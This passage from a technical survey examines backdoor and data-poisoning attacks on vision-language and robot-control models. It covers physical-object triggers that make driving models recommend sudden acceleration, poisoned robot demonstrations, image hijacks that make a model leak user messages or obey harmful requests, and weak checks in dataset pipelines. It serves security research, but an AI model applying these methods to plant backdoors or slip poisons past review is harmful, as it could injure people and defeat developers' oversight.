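Nobody seems to have added an independent safety set such as VLGuard to a VLM's poisoned training data and then tested the model with the trigger. The original ImgTrojan might be more vulnerable to this defence than the attacks in *BackdoorVLM*, because its photograph only makes the model recite a text. Safety training that taught the model to resist that text could block the harmful answer even if nobody found the photograph.

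## Physical objects as triggers in driving and robot models

A patch trigger works only if the attacker can alter the image before the model receives it. A car or robot takes images from its own cameras, so an attacker without access to its software has to place a physical object in the scene as the trigger. The object must activate the backdoor at different distances, from different angles and in different light. Because the model's output controls movement, an activated backdoor can injure someone.

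### A red balloon in the road

Some experimental driving systems show a camera image to a VLM, ask it for the safe action, and pass its answer to conventional planning software that controls the car. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye et al., 2024) presents BadVLMDriver, an attack that makes the VLM in such a system recommend sudden acceleration or braking when a chosen object is in view. The attacker trains and supplies the model, so this is a training-level attack.

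Photographing balloons on thousands of roads would take too long, so the attacker generates the examples:

1. An image editor, InstructPix2Pix, adds the object to a photograph of a road.
2. The unmodified VLM describes the safe action for the edited picture.
3. A language model replaces that action with the attacker's and leaves the other words alone.

In one example, the VLM's original answer recommends stopping because a football in the street is a hazard. The rewritten answer gives the same reason for accelerating suddenly.

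Each poisoned example has a benign twin, which is the photograph before editing with the VLM's own answer. Training minimises

$$\alpha \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \ell(I_\tau, x, y^*) \; + \; (1 - \alpha) \sum_{\text{twins}} \ell(I, x, y)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the poisoned examples. The twins teach the model that the object, and nothing else about the road, calls for the attacker's action. When Ni and colleagues left them out, the model recommended that action for 96% to 100% of ordinary road images. When they kept the twins but replaced the rewritten answers with one fixed sentence, it did so for 35% to 83%. They suspect that the model overfitted to the sentence. The fixed refusal in *BackdoorVLM* caused no such trouble, but there only about 1% of the examples were poisoned, compared with half here.

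The 6,000 training examples came from 3,000 front-camera photographs in nuScenes, a driving dataset. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 on another 1,000 nuScenes photographs. The first figure in each cell is the success rate after the editor added the object, and the second is the false activation rate on unedited photographs.

| Object | Brake suddenly | Accelerate suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 89.3% / 3.7% | 87.6% / 1.6% |
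| Balloon | 80.4% / 0.3% | 89.5% / 1.1% |
| Football | 70.5% / 1.1% | 65.2% / 0.5% |
| Rose | 67.6% / 1.9% | 70.1% / 1.8% |
| Fire hydrant | 65.3% / 0.9% | 57.8% / 2.1% |

Attacks on MiniGPT-4 succeeded somewhat less often, at rates of 57% to 79%. On ordinary questions from VQA v2, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored about 79.6 instead of 79.8.

All of the triggered images behind these rates had been edited and none of the clean ones had, so a model could score well by recognising traces of the editing instead of the object. Tests on unedited photographs of real objects rule this out, and Ni and colleagues ran them for three of the five objects. They used 25 photographs of traffic cones, 25 of footballs and 100 of people holding red balloons, taking some themselves and finding others online. LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration for 92% of the balloon photographs, though with a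 sample of 100 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 96%. The attack tended to fail in cluttered scenes, such as one with many bicycles.

Ni and colleagues pair the 92% with a false activation rate of 0.3%, but the two figures were measured on different images. The 0.3% is the share of nuScenes road photographs without balloons for which the model recommended accelerating. They report this figure in their summary and an ablation, but give 1.1% for the same object and action in their main results. They don't report how the model responded to similar photographs of people without balloons, or to objects resembling a balloon, such as a red umbrella.

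If a car queried the model once a second and errors were independent, it would receive a false recommendation to accelerate about every five and a half minutes at an error rate of 0.3%, and every minute and a half at 1.1%. Errors on successive images are not independent, so they would probably come in bursts, but a test drive of a few hours would very likely reveal them even at the lower rate.

None of the tests took place in a moving car. The model received single still images and wrote text, and no planning software acted on that text. Such software might refuse to accelerate towards a pedestrian. But a real balloon would appear in many images, each giving the backdoor another chance to activate.

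An outsider who contributes data could imitate much of this attack by submitting the benign twins along with the poisoned examples, because with $\alpha$ at 1/2 the formula is ordinary training on the mixed data. The attack still worked with $\alpha$ at 1/6, the lowest nonzero weight that Ni and colleagues tried. But a sixth of the training signal is much more than most outsiders could supply, and anyone who read the poisoned answers would see that they recommend accelerating towards a football.

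### From images to movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions, without separate planning software. For a typical arm, one action is seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing the gripper.

OpenVLA, a widely used open model with 7 billion parameters, writes these numbers as tokens. It divides the range of each number into 256 bins and has a token for each bin. For example, if the hand can move up to 5 cm back or forward in one step, each bin covers about 0.04 cm, and the model writes the token for bin 180 to move the hand 2 cm forward. Seven tokens make one action. Training uses the same loss as visual instruction tuning, with action tokens in place of response words.

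Other VLAs produce continuous numbers. The models π0 and π0.5 use flow matching, which turns random noise into an action in small steps. Let $a$ be the action in a training example, $z$ random noise and $s$ a number between 0 and 1. A network $v$ learns to minimise

$$\lVert v\big((1 - s)\,z + s\,a,\; s,\; I,\; x\big) - (a - z) \rVert_2^2$$

so that, given a half-finished action, the image and the instruction, it can tell which way the finished action lies. A poisoned example changes that direction when the trigger is present, where in OpenVLA it would raise the probability of a token.

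Each training example is a demonstration, a recording of a whole task with an instruction, the camera images and the action that followed each image. The poison rate for a VLA is usually the fraction of demonstrations that are poisoned, although each demonstration contains hundreds of steps.

When the robot is in use, the VLA predicts one action or a short series of them, the arm moves, and the cameras supply new images for the next prediction. In one common simulator set-up, a task lasts up to 220 steps and the model plans again every five, which makes up to 44 decisions. An attack's success rate per decision can therefore differ greatly from its success rate per task. If a trigger caused a task-ending error in 5% of decisions, independently of each other, the robot would fail its task about 90% of the time. If the attacker instead needed all 44 decisions to follow the attacker's plan, and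 each did so 95% of the time, the robot would complete the attacker's task only about 10% of the time. Real robots can recover from small errors, so steering a robot is easier than this calculation suggests, but disrupting its task is still much easier.

Papers therefore measure success differently. A disruptive attack succeeds when the robot fails its instructed task, and a targeted attack succeeds when it completes a task the attacker chose. Because robots also fail without an attacker, the success rate of a disruptive attack needs the same correction as the rate of false answers did.

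### Making a robot fail

*BadVLA* (2025) describes a two-stage disruptive attack by someone the victim pays to train the model. This attacker can change the loss and the order of training.

The first stage trains the perception module, the part that processes the images. Write $F$ for the original module and $F'$ for the altered copy. The attacker minimises the average of

$$\lVert F'(I) - F(I) \rVert_2^2 \; - \; \alpha \, \lVert F'(I_\tau) - F'(I) \rVert_2^2$$

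The first term keeps the features of ordinary images unchanged, and the second pushes the features of triggered images away from them. The cosine similarity between the two kinds of features fell from 0.98 to 0.21. In the second stage, the attacker freezes this module and trains the rest of the model on only clean demonstrations. This training doesn't include the unusual features that the trigger produces, so the rest of the model doesn't learn to respond to them sensibly.

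BadVision, Liu and Zhang's attack on vision encoders, moves the features of triggered images towards those of a picture the attacker chooses. BadVLA only moves them away from their normal features, so the attacker can't choose what the robot does. In the trajectories shown in the BadVLA paper, the arm starts normally, then drifts off course and misses the object.

The experiments used versions of OpenVLA in LIBERO, a simulator with four sets of ten tasks such as picking up an object and placing it somewhere. The triggers were a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. Without a trigger, the backdoored models completed 93% to 100% of tasks. With one, they completed 0% to 5%. *BadVLA* combines these figures into a single score,

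$$\text{ASR} = \left(1 - \frac{p_\tau}{q_\tau}\right) \frac{p}{q}$$

capped at 100%, where $p$ is the backdoored model's task success, $q$ is the clean model's, and $\tau$ marks the rates with the trigger in view. For the mug on one set of tasks, the backdoored model completed 100% without the trigger and 5% with it, and the clean model 98.3% and 95%. The score is therefore 96.4%. This formula is better than a plain failure rate because it gives the attacker no credit for tasks the clean model also fails, or for wrecking the model altogether.

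*BadVLA* also reports that plain data poisoning fails. The poisoned examples in its comparison paired a trigger with random actions, and the resulting models completed 0% of tasks with or without the trigger. This is a weak test because random actions give the model no consistent response to learn, so a contributor who wanted a working backdoor would not choose them. Random actions also don't explain why the models failed every clean task, for every trigger and every set of tasks. A second baseline with a different loss also completed 0% of tasks, so something probably went wrong in training both.

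### Making an arm do a different task

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, found that existing attacks made robots either fail or stop. One of these, TabVLA, trains the model to open the gripper. The paper's own attack, BackdoorVLA, makes a robot carry out a different task from start to finish. For example, a robot told to put a cup on a plate picks up something else and throws it away.

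The attacker takes a few demonstrations from each task, adds an object to the images and a short phrase to the instruction, and replaces the recorded actions with those of the attacker's task. Li and colleagues poisoned 4% of all demonstrations and trained on the mixture. Their formula averages the clean and poisoned losses separately, which taken literally would give each poisoned demonstration 24 times the weight of a clean one. But they describe ordinary training on a mixed dataset, and another group that later trained BackdoorVLA for a comparison also sampled at random from the mixture, so it seems fair to count this as a data-level attack.

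The object in the simulator was a popcorn container. The table shows how often the robot completed the attacker's task, averaged over the four sets of LIBERO tasks. Li and colleagues trained separate models for each kind of trigger.

| Model | Object only | Phrase only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 50.4% | 86.4% | 75.4% |
| SpatialVLA | 46.8% | 58.7% | 51.6% |
| π0-FAST (π0 with action tokens) | 41.5% | 55.0% | 48.2% |

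The phrase was the more effective trigger, as text triggers were in *BackdoorVLM*. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA followed the attacker's plan 100% of the time with the phrase and 5.3% with the object. The phrase also worked better alone than with the object, which is less obvious because the model could have ignored the object. Li and colleagues attribute this to interaction between the two triggers during learning. The object might also change the scene enough to make the arm less accurate.

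The object is easier for an attacker to introduce than the phrase. Anyone who can reach the robot's table can put a popcorn container on it, but the phrase has to be in the instruction that the robot's owner gives.

In these experiments, the attacker's task was always another task from the same benchmark. The robot's training data probably already included clean demonstrations of similar movements, so the poison only had to connect those movements to the trigger. Li and colleagues argue that a backdoor can teach a robot actions beyond its original abilities, but their simulator results don't test that.

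The attack was also tested on a real Franka arm controlled by π0-FAST, with a blue cube and the phrase as the trigger. One model was trained to put a piece of fried chicken into a rubbish can and another to put it on a plate. On average, the arm completed the attacker's task in 50% of trials and ordinary tasks in 60%, so the backdoor may have worked nearly as well as the arm's general performance allowed. TabVLA, which only needs the gripper to open, succeeded in more than 90% of trials in the simulator but 20% on the same real arm with the same model, so a high success rate in simulation may not carry over to a real arm.

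Li and colleagues also re-ran BadVLA and report failure rates near 100% on all three models. They count every failed task as a successful attack, and acknowledge that this mixes the attack's effect with the model's own limits. This problem can be large for SpatialVLA, since versions of it with a BackdoorVLA backdoor completed only 14% to 23% of the longest tasks even without a trigger.

### The arm's pose as a trigger

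Some VLAs also receive the current angles of the arm's joints. State Backdoor, a 2026 attack, uses these readings as its trigger, so nothing unusual needs to appear in the image or the instruction. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) reproduces it on SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters, and extends it with attacks that a word can switch off.

In this version, the trigger is the arm's starting pose plus a small learned offset. The policy receives these same readings at every step, regardless of where the arm has moved. An attacker couldn't produce this input by positioning the arm before it starts, because the true readings change as soon as the arm moves. The attacker would have to tamper with the sensor data, which takes far more access than leaving a mug on a table.

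Syeda and Elmahallawy poisoned 20% of the demonstrations. In the switchable attack, half of the poisoned demonstrations pair the false joint readings and an activation word in the instruction with a fixed wrong action. The other half pair the same readings and a restoring word with the correct actions. The model therefore has to rely on the word as well as the readings.

The tests used 100 recorded frames from each of two datasets, cube sorting and pick-and-place. An attack succeeds on a frame if the first action the model predicts is close to the attacker's wrong action. State Backdoor succeeded on 86% of cube-sorting frames and 74% of pick-and-place frames, and the switchable attack succeeded on 67% and 66%. The switchable attack never activated when the restoring word was present. A version that also required a pattern in the image succeeded on 71% and 63%.

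These figures describe predictions that no robot carried out. SmolVLA predicts 50 steps at a time, and in cube sorting about 67% of those steps matched the wrong action under the switchable attack, so the match lasts beyond the first action.

A restoring word is also of doubtful value, because the attack already needs an activation word, and an attacker who wanted the robot to behave normally could usually leave that word out. Syeda and Elmahallawy report that one outlier detector flagged far fewer actions under the switchable attacks than under State Backdoor, but two other detectors still caught the switchable attacks on both datasets.

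Their experiments on OpenVLA provide little evidence about poses, because that model takes no joint readings. They wrote the readings into the instruction instead, so the trigger was text. The switchable attack succeeded 28% to 50% of the time. They also filmed a physical arm missing its grasp after the activation word and recovering after the restoring word, but they had programmed those movements by hand rather than using a trained model.

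### One poisoned demonstration in a hundred

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) aimed to steer a robot by poisoning only 1% of the demonstrations, which meant replacing 5 of 500 on one set of LIBERO tasks. The trigger is an extra object, which the robot is meant to pick up and place on a plate or similar destination, whatever the instruction asks for. The attack leaves the instruction unchanged.

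In the first step of their method, the attacker adjusts the object's surface pattern, size and position while keeping the weights of a copy of the VLA fixed. The loss rewards shifting attention from the instructed object to this one, reducing attention to the words that name the instructed object, and predicting the actions the attacker wants. A renderer makes this possible by passing gradients back to the object, much as feature collision passes them back to pixels.

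The attacker then trains the model with two sets of added weights. Leaving out constants, a layer that normally multiplies its input $x$ by the weights $W$ now computes

$$h = (W + C)\,x, \qquad z = h + T h$$

Clean demonstrations update only $C$ and poisoned ones update only $T$, so the clean 99% of examples can't overwrite what the model learns from the poisoned 1%. A further step adjusts each update to $T$ so that it doesn't worsen ordinary performance. At the end, the attacker multiplies everything into a single set of weights, which leaves no separate part to find and remove.

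Across OpenVLA, its successor OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, the robot completed the attacker's task 78.2% of the time. The success rate on ordinary tasks was 3.8 percentage points below the published rate for the clean models. Huang and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real arm, using 200 clean and 2 poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks, with an extra blue cup as the trigger. In 80 trials with the cup present, the arm put the cup on the plate 46 times and failed its instructed task 72 times. It also failed in 32 of 80 trials without the cup, so the trigger accounts for about 40 of the 72 failures.

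The arm completed ordinary tasks 48 times in 80 and placed the cup almost as often. On the hardest task, moving a toy apple into a bowl and then into a tray, the attack succeeded 70% of the time and the ordinary task 30%, presumably because moving one cup is easier.

Two of the four models, π0 and π0.5, use flow matching, and they were about as easy to steer as the others. FlowHijack (An et al., 2026) is designed specifically for flow-matching models. Huang and colleagues group it with BadVLA among the attacks that disrupt or alter a robot's behaviour without making it complete a task the attacker chose.

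### Whether contributed demonstrations can steer a robot

The table compares what the attacks require and achieve. The last two rows show re-runs by Huang and colleagues, who gave both attacks the same object and target demonstrations they used for their own attack. GoBA is an earlier attack that uses an object alone.

| Attack | Trigger | Attacker controls | Poison rate | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
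| BadVLMDriver | everyday object | data, training run | 50% | still photographs | targeted, 92% with a balloon |
| BadVLA | patch, mug or stick | loss, training run | no fixed rate | simulator | disruptive, 0–5% of tasks completed |
| BackdoorVLA | object and phrase | data | 4% | simulator; real arm | targeted, 58%; 50% |
| State Backdoor, re-run | joint readings | data | 20% | recorded frames | disruptive, 74–86% |
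| Switchable attack | joint readings and word | data | 20% | recorded frames | disruptive, 66–67% |
| Huang and colleagues | redesigned object | data, loss, training run | 1% | simulator; real arm | targeted, 78%; 57.5% |
| GoBA, re-run | object | data | 1% | simulator | targeted, 13% |
| BackdoorVLA, re-run | object and phrase | data | 1% | simulator | targeted, 16% |

BackdoorVLA is the best evidence that someone who only contributes demonstrations can steer a robot. Its simulator results cover three models, and it worked on a physical arm. It still succeeded 46% of the time in the simulator with the object alone, which is the more practical trigger, but Li and colleagues didn't test that on the real arm.

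At a poison rate of 1%, ordinary poisoning mostly fails to steer the model. On OpenVLA, BackdoorVLA's success rate appears to drop abruptly, from 61% at a poison rate of 2% to 11% at 1%. But these figures come from different groups that used different target tasks and standards of success, so the drop can't be attributed to the poison rate alone.

In the same re-runs, poisoning 1% of the demonstrations did disrupt the robots' work. Averaged over the four models, robots failed their instructed task about 80% of the time with GoBA's trigger and 78% with BackdoorVLA's. Clean models failed about 13% of the time with the same object in view. Five bad demonstrations in 500 can therefore make a robot fail most of the time when a certain cup is on the table.

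Many of those failures also came closer to steering the robot than the targeted rates suggest. Huang and colleagues counted a placement only if the object stayed near the centre of the plate, almost motionless, for 12 steps in a row. On OpenVLA-OFT, BackdoorVLA met this standard in 14.8% of runs on one set of tasks, but the arm grasped, lifted and released the attacker's object in about 60%. An attacker who wanted to break a glass would count those runs as successes.

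A contributor with a copy of the model may be able to do much better by redesigning the object, since this doesn't require control of the training run. The following results are for OpenVLA-OFT on the same tasks, at a poison rate of 1%.

| | Ordinary shared training | Separate weights for clean and poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Original object | 7.6% (GoBA) | 20.4% |
| Redesigned object | 68.8% | 86.4% |

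Redesigning the object raised the success rate far more than controlling the training did, although the comparison down the first column isn't exact because GoBA's run started from different weights. Taken at face value, the 68.8% is what an outsider could achieve with five demonstrations, but there are two reasons to expect less. Huang and colleagues normally keep the attention losses for poisoned examples during training, which an outsider could not add, and it is unclear whether they removed them for this test. The attacker also optimised the object on the same model that the victim then trained, whereas a real victim might use a different one.

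The work needed to poison 1% of a dataset depends on the dataset's size. OpenVLA's original training used 970,000 demonstrations, so an attacker would need 9,700 recordings, each of a robot completing a task. Developers often adapt such a model to a new workplace with a few hundred demonstrations, and an attacker could record 1% of those in an afternoon. As with Shadowcast's 50 images, it isn't known whether five poisoned demonstrations would still be enough in a much larger dataset.

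Anyone who watches the poisoned demonstrations can also recognise them easily, for example because the arm picks up a cup when the instruction is to pick up a bowl. None of these attacks has a clean-label version, in which the recorded movement matches the instruction, so for now an attacker depends on nobody checking the recordings.

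## How poisoned training images differ from adversarial images at use

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered so that a finished model responds wrongly when shown it in a conversation. Attackers make such images much as they make clean-label poisons, by optimising small pixel changes against a vision encoder. Unlike an adversarial image, a poisoned image enters the training set and changes the model's weights, so it affects what the model says about other images.

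### One politician, two attacks

Suppose an attacker wants a VLM to call Donald Trump "Joe Biden". To make a Shadowcast poison, the attacker gives a photograph of Biden features like those of a photograph of Trump, then submits it with a caption that names Biden. To attack a finished model, the attacker swaps the two photographs. With $x_T$ for the photograph of Trump, $x_B$ for the one of Biden and $F$ for the encoder, the attacker solves

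$$\min_x \lVert F(x) - F(x_B) \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x_T \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

An adversarial image at use might look like Trump but have features like Biden's. A clean model already associates those features with Biden's name, so if the match is close enough, the model immediately gives the wrong name.

A successfully poisoned model misnames nearly every photograph of Trump, including those that users take themselves. An adversarial image makes a clean model misname only that image, so the model still names him correctly in another picture from the same event.

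Poisoned and adversarial images should take about the same time to optimise on the same encoder. The adversarial images are then ready to use, while the poisoned ones still have to get into a training set. An attacker who only cares about the pictures in one news story would gain nothing from that extra step.

An attacker who alters an image at use can test it on a copy of the model and keep optimising it until the model gives the wrong name. A poisoner can test the attack on a surrogate model but learns whether it worked only after the developer has trained the real one. Poisoned images can match their target features less closely, because many weak examples add up during training, whereas an adversarial image has to change the answer by itself.

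| | Poisoned training images | Adversarial image at use |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act at the time of use | nobody, unless the poison plants a backdoor that needs a trigger | someone who brings the altered image into the conversation |
| Who is harmed | anyone who asks about the subject, or anyone a triggered answer affects | users who load the image, or third parties if the user is the attacker |
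| How long it lasts | until the developer repairs or replaces the model | while the image remains in the input |
| Access needed | a way to contribute training data, often with a copy of an encoder | a way to supply an image, often with the model's weights |
| Cost of trying again | new poisons and another training run | another optimisation |
| Repair | find the poison and retrain, or remove its effect from the weights | remove the image |

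Removing an adversarial image is easy, but the model remains vulnerable to the next one. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) points to slow progress on this problem in image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy under adversarial changes of up to 8/255 rose only from 65.9% in October 2020 to 70.7% in August 2023. A developer who finds all the poisoned examples can retrain without them, but anyone who has already downloaded the poisoned model still has it.

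### Controlling a clean model with one image

Bailey and colleagues use "image hijack" for an adversarial image that imposes a chosen behaviour on a model. They attacked a version of LLaVA built on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model. Write $B(x)$ for the response the attacker wants to instruction $x$. The attacker looks for the image that minimises

$$\sum_x \ell\big(I, x, B(x)\big)$$

This is the loss from visual instruction tuning, but the attacker adjusts the pixels of $I$ and keeps the weights fixed. Summing over many instructions makes one image work on instructions that weren't in the sum. For the attack that makes the model output a fixed sentence, Bailey and colleagues optimised each image on a set of 52,000 instructions for up to 12 hours on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics card, and tested it on 1,000 other instructions.

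The four behaviours of the model tested were recommending a download from the attacker's website, writing a command that emails the user's message to the attacker, complying with harmful requests, and answering as if the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome.

The false fact required a different target, because most questions have the same answer wherever the tower stands. Bailey and colleagues told the model in text that the tower had moved, recorded its next-token probabilities, and optimised the image to make the model reproduce them without that text. The probabilities carry some information about the text even when the written answer doesn't change.

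| Largest pixel change | Fixed sentence | Leaked message | Harmful request | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |
| Unaltered image | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

The false-fact test had 20 questions, so 5% is a single answer. With no limit on pixel changes, the model not only repeated the claim but also named the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower.

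The person who loads an image hijack may be its victim, for example when an attacker puts the image on a web page and waits for someone's assistant to read it. A patch 60 pixels wide, covering about 7% of the image, made the model output a set sentence 95% of the time when the patch's position was fixed. When the position varied, the patch had to cover about half the image to reach 98%.

### Whether hijacks work on other models

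Bailey and colleagues' hijacks didn't transfer to other models. Images optimised on LLaVA-13B never made BLIP-2 output the fixed sentence, and images optimised on BLIP-2 never made LLaVA output it. An image optimised on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but 0% on BLIP-2.

The image did lower BLIP-2's loss on the attacker's sentence, from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If this loss is an average per token, the typical probability of each correct token rose from about 0.7% to between 2% and 5%. That is far too low to produce the whole sentence reliably, though Bailey and colleagues think optimising the image on more models might help.

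Images that only change what a model recognizes seem to transfer to other models more easily than hijacks, which have to convey an instruction. Bailey and colleagues cite two such recognition attacks from 2023, by Zhao and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues, that worked on models whose weights the attacker didn't have. The altered photograph of Trump also changes only what a model recognizes.

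These transfer tests are three years old and involve much earlier models, so they are poor evidence about current ones.

### A backdoor that needs no training access

In *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024) present AnyDoor, an attack that makes a clean model behave as if it had a backdoor. The attacker adds the same pattern, called a universal perturbation, to every image. The model should then answer ordinary questions normally but produce the attacker's sentence when a question contains a trigger word.

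Write $I_k^{+}$ for image $k$ with the pattern added, $x_{k,\tau}$ for its question with the trigger word, and $y_k$ for the model's answer to the unaltered image. The attacker chooses the pattern that minimises

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ w_1\, \ell\big(I_k^{+}, x_{k,\tau}, y^*\big) + w_2\, \ell\big(I_k^{+}, x_k, y_k\big) \Big]$$

The loss for computing an adversarial pattern has the same two parts as the loss for training a backdoor, one for the attacker's response and one for normal behaviour. The model's weights stay fixed, so if the trigger word becomes known, the attacker can compute a new pattern for a different word. The attacker doesn't need the training data but does need the weights to compute the gradients.

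Lu and colleagues optimised patterns on 40 image-question pairs for 500 steps and tested them on 200 others. On LLaVA-1.5-7B with questions from VQA v2, a noisy border 6 pixels wide made the model output the attacker's exact sentence 89.5% of the time. Faint noise of up to 32/255 over the whole image did so 52.5% of the time. The border is visible, and the noise limit is four times Shadowcast's.

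The border pattern also changed the model's answers when the trigger word was absent. These answers scored 73.1 out of 100 against the model's original answers on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. Some of the difference may be harmless rephrasing.

Lu and colleagues suggest sticking the pattern onto a robot's camera, where it would affect every image until someone removed it. The attack would then last much longer than one conversation, and someone could activate it just by saying the trigger word. Their camera demonstrations are conceptual. In digital tests, cropping and resizing barely affected the border's success rate on VQA v2, but random noise reduced it to 74.0%. A real sticker would also have to work despite blur and changing light.

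### Does only poisoning meet Shadowcast's three criteria?

Xu and colleagues compare attacks by whether they affect responses to everyday, harmless prompts, escape human inspection, and deceive with free-form text. They claim that only poisoning a VLM meets all three criteria. In their comparison, attacks on already trained VLMs meet the last two but don't reach ordinary users, because the user has to supply a malicious prompt.

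That is true of a jailbreak, but image hijacks work with harmless prompts. With perturbations limited to 8/255, as in Shadowcast, the model produced the fixed sentence in response to 99% of ordinary instructions. Xu and colleagues cite this work as an attack that alters model behaviour, but they use jailbreaking as the example in their comparison. They also say that adversarial attacks on image classifiers reach ordinary users, and an altered photograph reaches the same people when a VLM reads it instead.

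Still, none of the hijacks meets all three criteria at once. A fixed advertisement isn't free-form deception, and the false fact worked on only one question in 20 at 8/255. It became reliable only when the image no longer had to look like an ordinary photograph.

The altered photograph of Trump is a better counterexample, because a user who asks an ordinary question about a normal-looking picture could get a fluent description of the wrong man. Zhao and colleagues used this approach before Shadowcast, in an attack that makes a model interpret one image as another. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) also targets people who ask ordinary questions.

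Attacks other than poisoning can therefore also meet the criteria as Xu and colleagues define them. Poisoning's advantage is that it can reach every user who asks about the subject.

### A text backdoor that an image can activate

*Under the Skin* (Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes backdoor infection, which combines both kinds of attack. Someone first plants a backdoor in a VLM using text alone, without altering any training images or changing the vision encoder. An attacker then activates the backdoor with an optimised image.

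The attack relies on the shared embedding space, in which the language model of most VLMs reads image vectors and word vectors as one sequence. Let $e$ be the vector for the trigger word and $P$ the connector. If the backdoor activates whenever $e$ appears anywhere in the sequence, the attacker only needs a perturbation $\delta$ for which

$$P\big(F(I + \delta)\big)_i = e$$

at some position $i$.

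Wang and colleagues' proof that such an image exists assumes that the attacker can run the encoder and connector backwards to recover an image from any vector. Real networks don't allow this, so the attacker uses gradient steps to bring the image's vectors closer to the trigger's. The gradients don't have to pass through the language model, so one step on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 took 10.6 trillion operations instead of 232.8 trillion.

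This is a white-box attack. The attacker knows the model's weights, the trigger word and its effect, but can't change the weights. An attacker with this access could also optimise an ordinary hijack. The backdoor makes the attack easier because the image only has to imitate the trigger word instead of forcing a whole response.

Wang and colleagues planted text backdoors using 200 ordinary prompts and 200 copies containing a trigger. To test the shared-embedding argument, they replaced 10% of an image's vectors with trigger vectors, without finding an image that would produce them. The table shows how often the models refused to describe COCO photographs before and after the replacement. When the trigger was in the text, all these models refused at least 99% of the time.

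| Model | Made-up word, before → after | Phrase, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 1% → 2% | 0% → 2% |
| InternVL-3-8B | 100% → 100% | 0% → 39.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% → 100% | 0% → 2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The argument holds for a single word in several models, but less well for the phrase, which always came at the start of the prompt in training. Position may therefore matter more than Wang and colleagues assume. The result for InternVL-3-8B with the made-up word is uninformative, because that model refused every photograph anyway.

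Llama-3.2 reads images through separate cross-attention layers, so image vectors never join the sequence of words. Its text backdoor worked, but trigger vectors in the image had no effect, even when they replaced 90% of the original image vectors. This fits the explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest cross-attention as a possible defence, but they tested only one model that uses it.

The attack was less reliable when it had to change actual pixels. Wang and colleagues tried 100 photographs on each of eight backdoored models, with up to 500 steps per photograph. They found working images for five models, with success rates of 100%, 83%, 48%, 4% and 4%. The search timed out on the other three, including both 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.6. Optimising through the whole model, as in a hijack, worked on three of the eight, with success rates of 100%, 71% and 24%.

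The paper's claim that infection can raise a backdoor's success rate by up to 330% needs similar caution. The figure appears to come from Gemma-3-4B, which produced an insult 18.5% of the time with one text trigger and 80% of the time with ten trigger vectors placed directly in the image's sequence. The text backdoor barely worked in that case, and no optimised image produced those vectors.

A developer who finds a text backdoor can't contain it just by blocking the trigger word in users' messages, because an image may still activate the backdoor until the developer removes it from the weights.

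## Why image-text training sets are hard to check

Developers rarely produce all of their own training data. They combine datasets that other people have published, and the images in those datasets often come from older collections or the open web.

### Where the examples come from

The first LLaVA instruction set took its photographs from COCO, a research collection of Flickr pictures, and its text from GPT-4. Later sets added charts, scanned documents, screenshots and web images, with text written by human annotators or other models. Dataset developers then merged these sets into larger ones.

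*FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) merged more than 200 public datasets into 24 million samples, with 17 million images and 89 million question-and-answer turns. The team collected the datasets from wherever their creators had posted them, including the Hugging Face hub (a site where anyone can upload data), GitHub, shared Google Drive folders and project websites. They found three common variants of AI2D, a set of science diagrams, online. An attacker who altered a source like these before the merger could affect everyone who trains on the merged dataset.

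Software discarded damaged images, cleaned the text and searched for near-duplicates. Human reviewers approved the plan for converting each dataset and looked at random samples of the output. Two Qwen models scored every turn from 1 to 5 on formatting, relevance, how much the question depended on the image, and how well the two matched.

These checks look for mistakes that an attacker's example needn't contain. The reviewers wanted to confirm that the conversion had preserved the original annotations, but it would preserve a poisoned annotation too. None of the four scores seems to measure whether the answer is true of the image. For example, a photograph of a lime with the question "What fruit is this?" and the answer "This is a lemon" is well formatted and on topic, and the question can't be answered without the picture. Wiedmann and colleagues also published the scores but didn't use them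 to filter the data, because models trained on the broader data did better in their tests.

*Bee* (2025) presents another open instruction set, Honey-Data-15M. Its 15 million question-answer pairs went through a pipeline that removes noise and adds written reasoning. If a false original answer gets through the cleaning, the pipeline could add reasoning that supports it.

*MONET* (2026) describes a dataset for image generators that relies more heavily on web crawls. Its makers started with 2.9 billion image-text pairs, mostly from LAION, COYO and CC12M. They removed unsafe images and duplicates, had several VLMs write new captions, added synthetic data, and ended up with 103.8 million pairs. They left out DataComp-1B because it overlaps heavily with LAION and COYO. An altered web image can therefore appear in several collections. These collections also stay in use for years. *TuringViT* (2026)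 describes training a vision encoder on images from DataComp-1B and LAION-2B, which came out in 2022.

### Images that change after someone lists them

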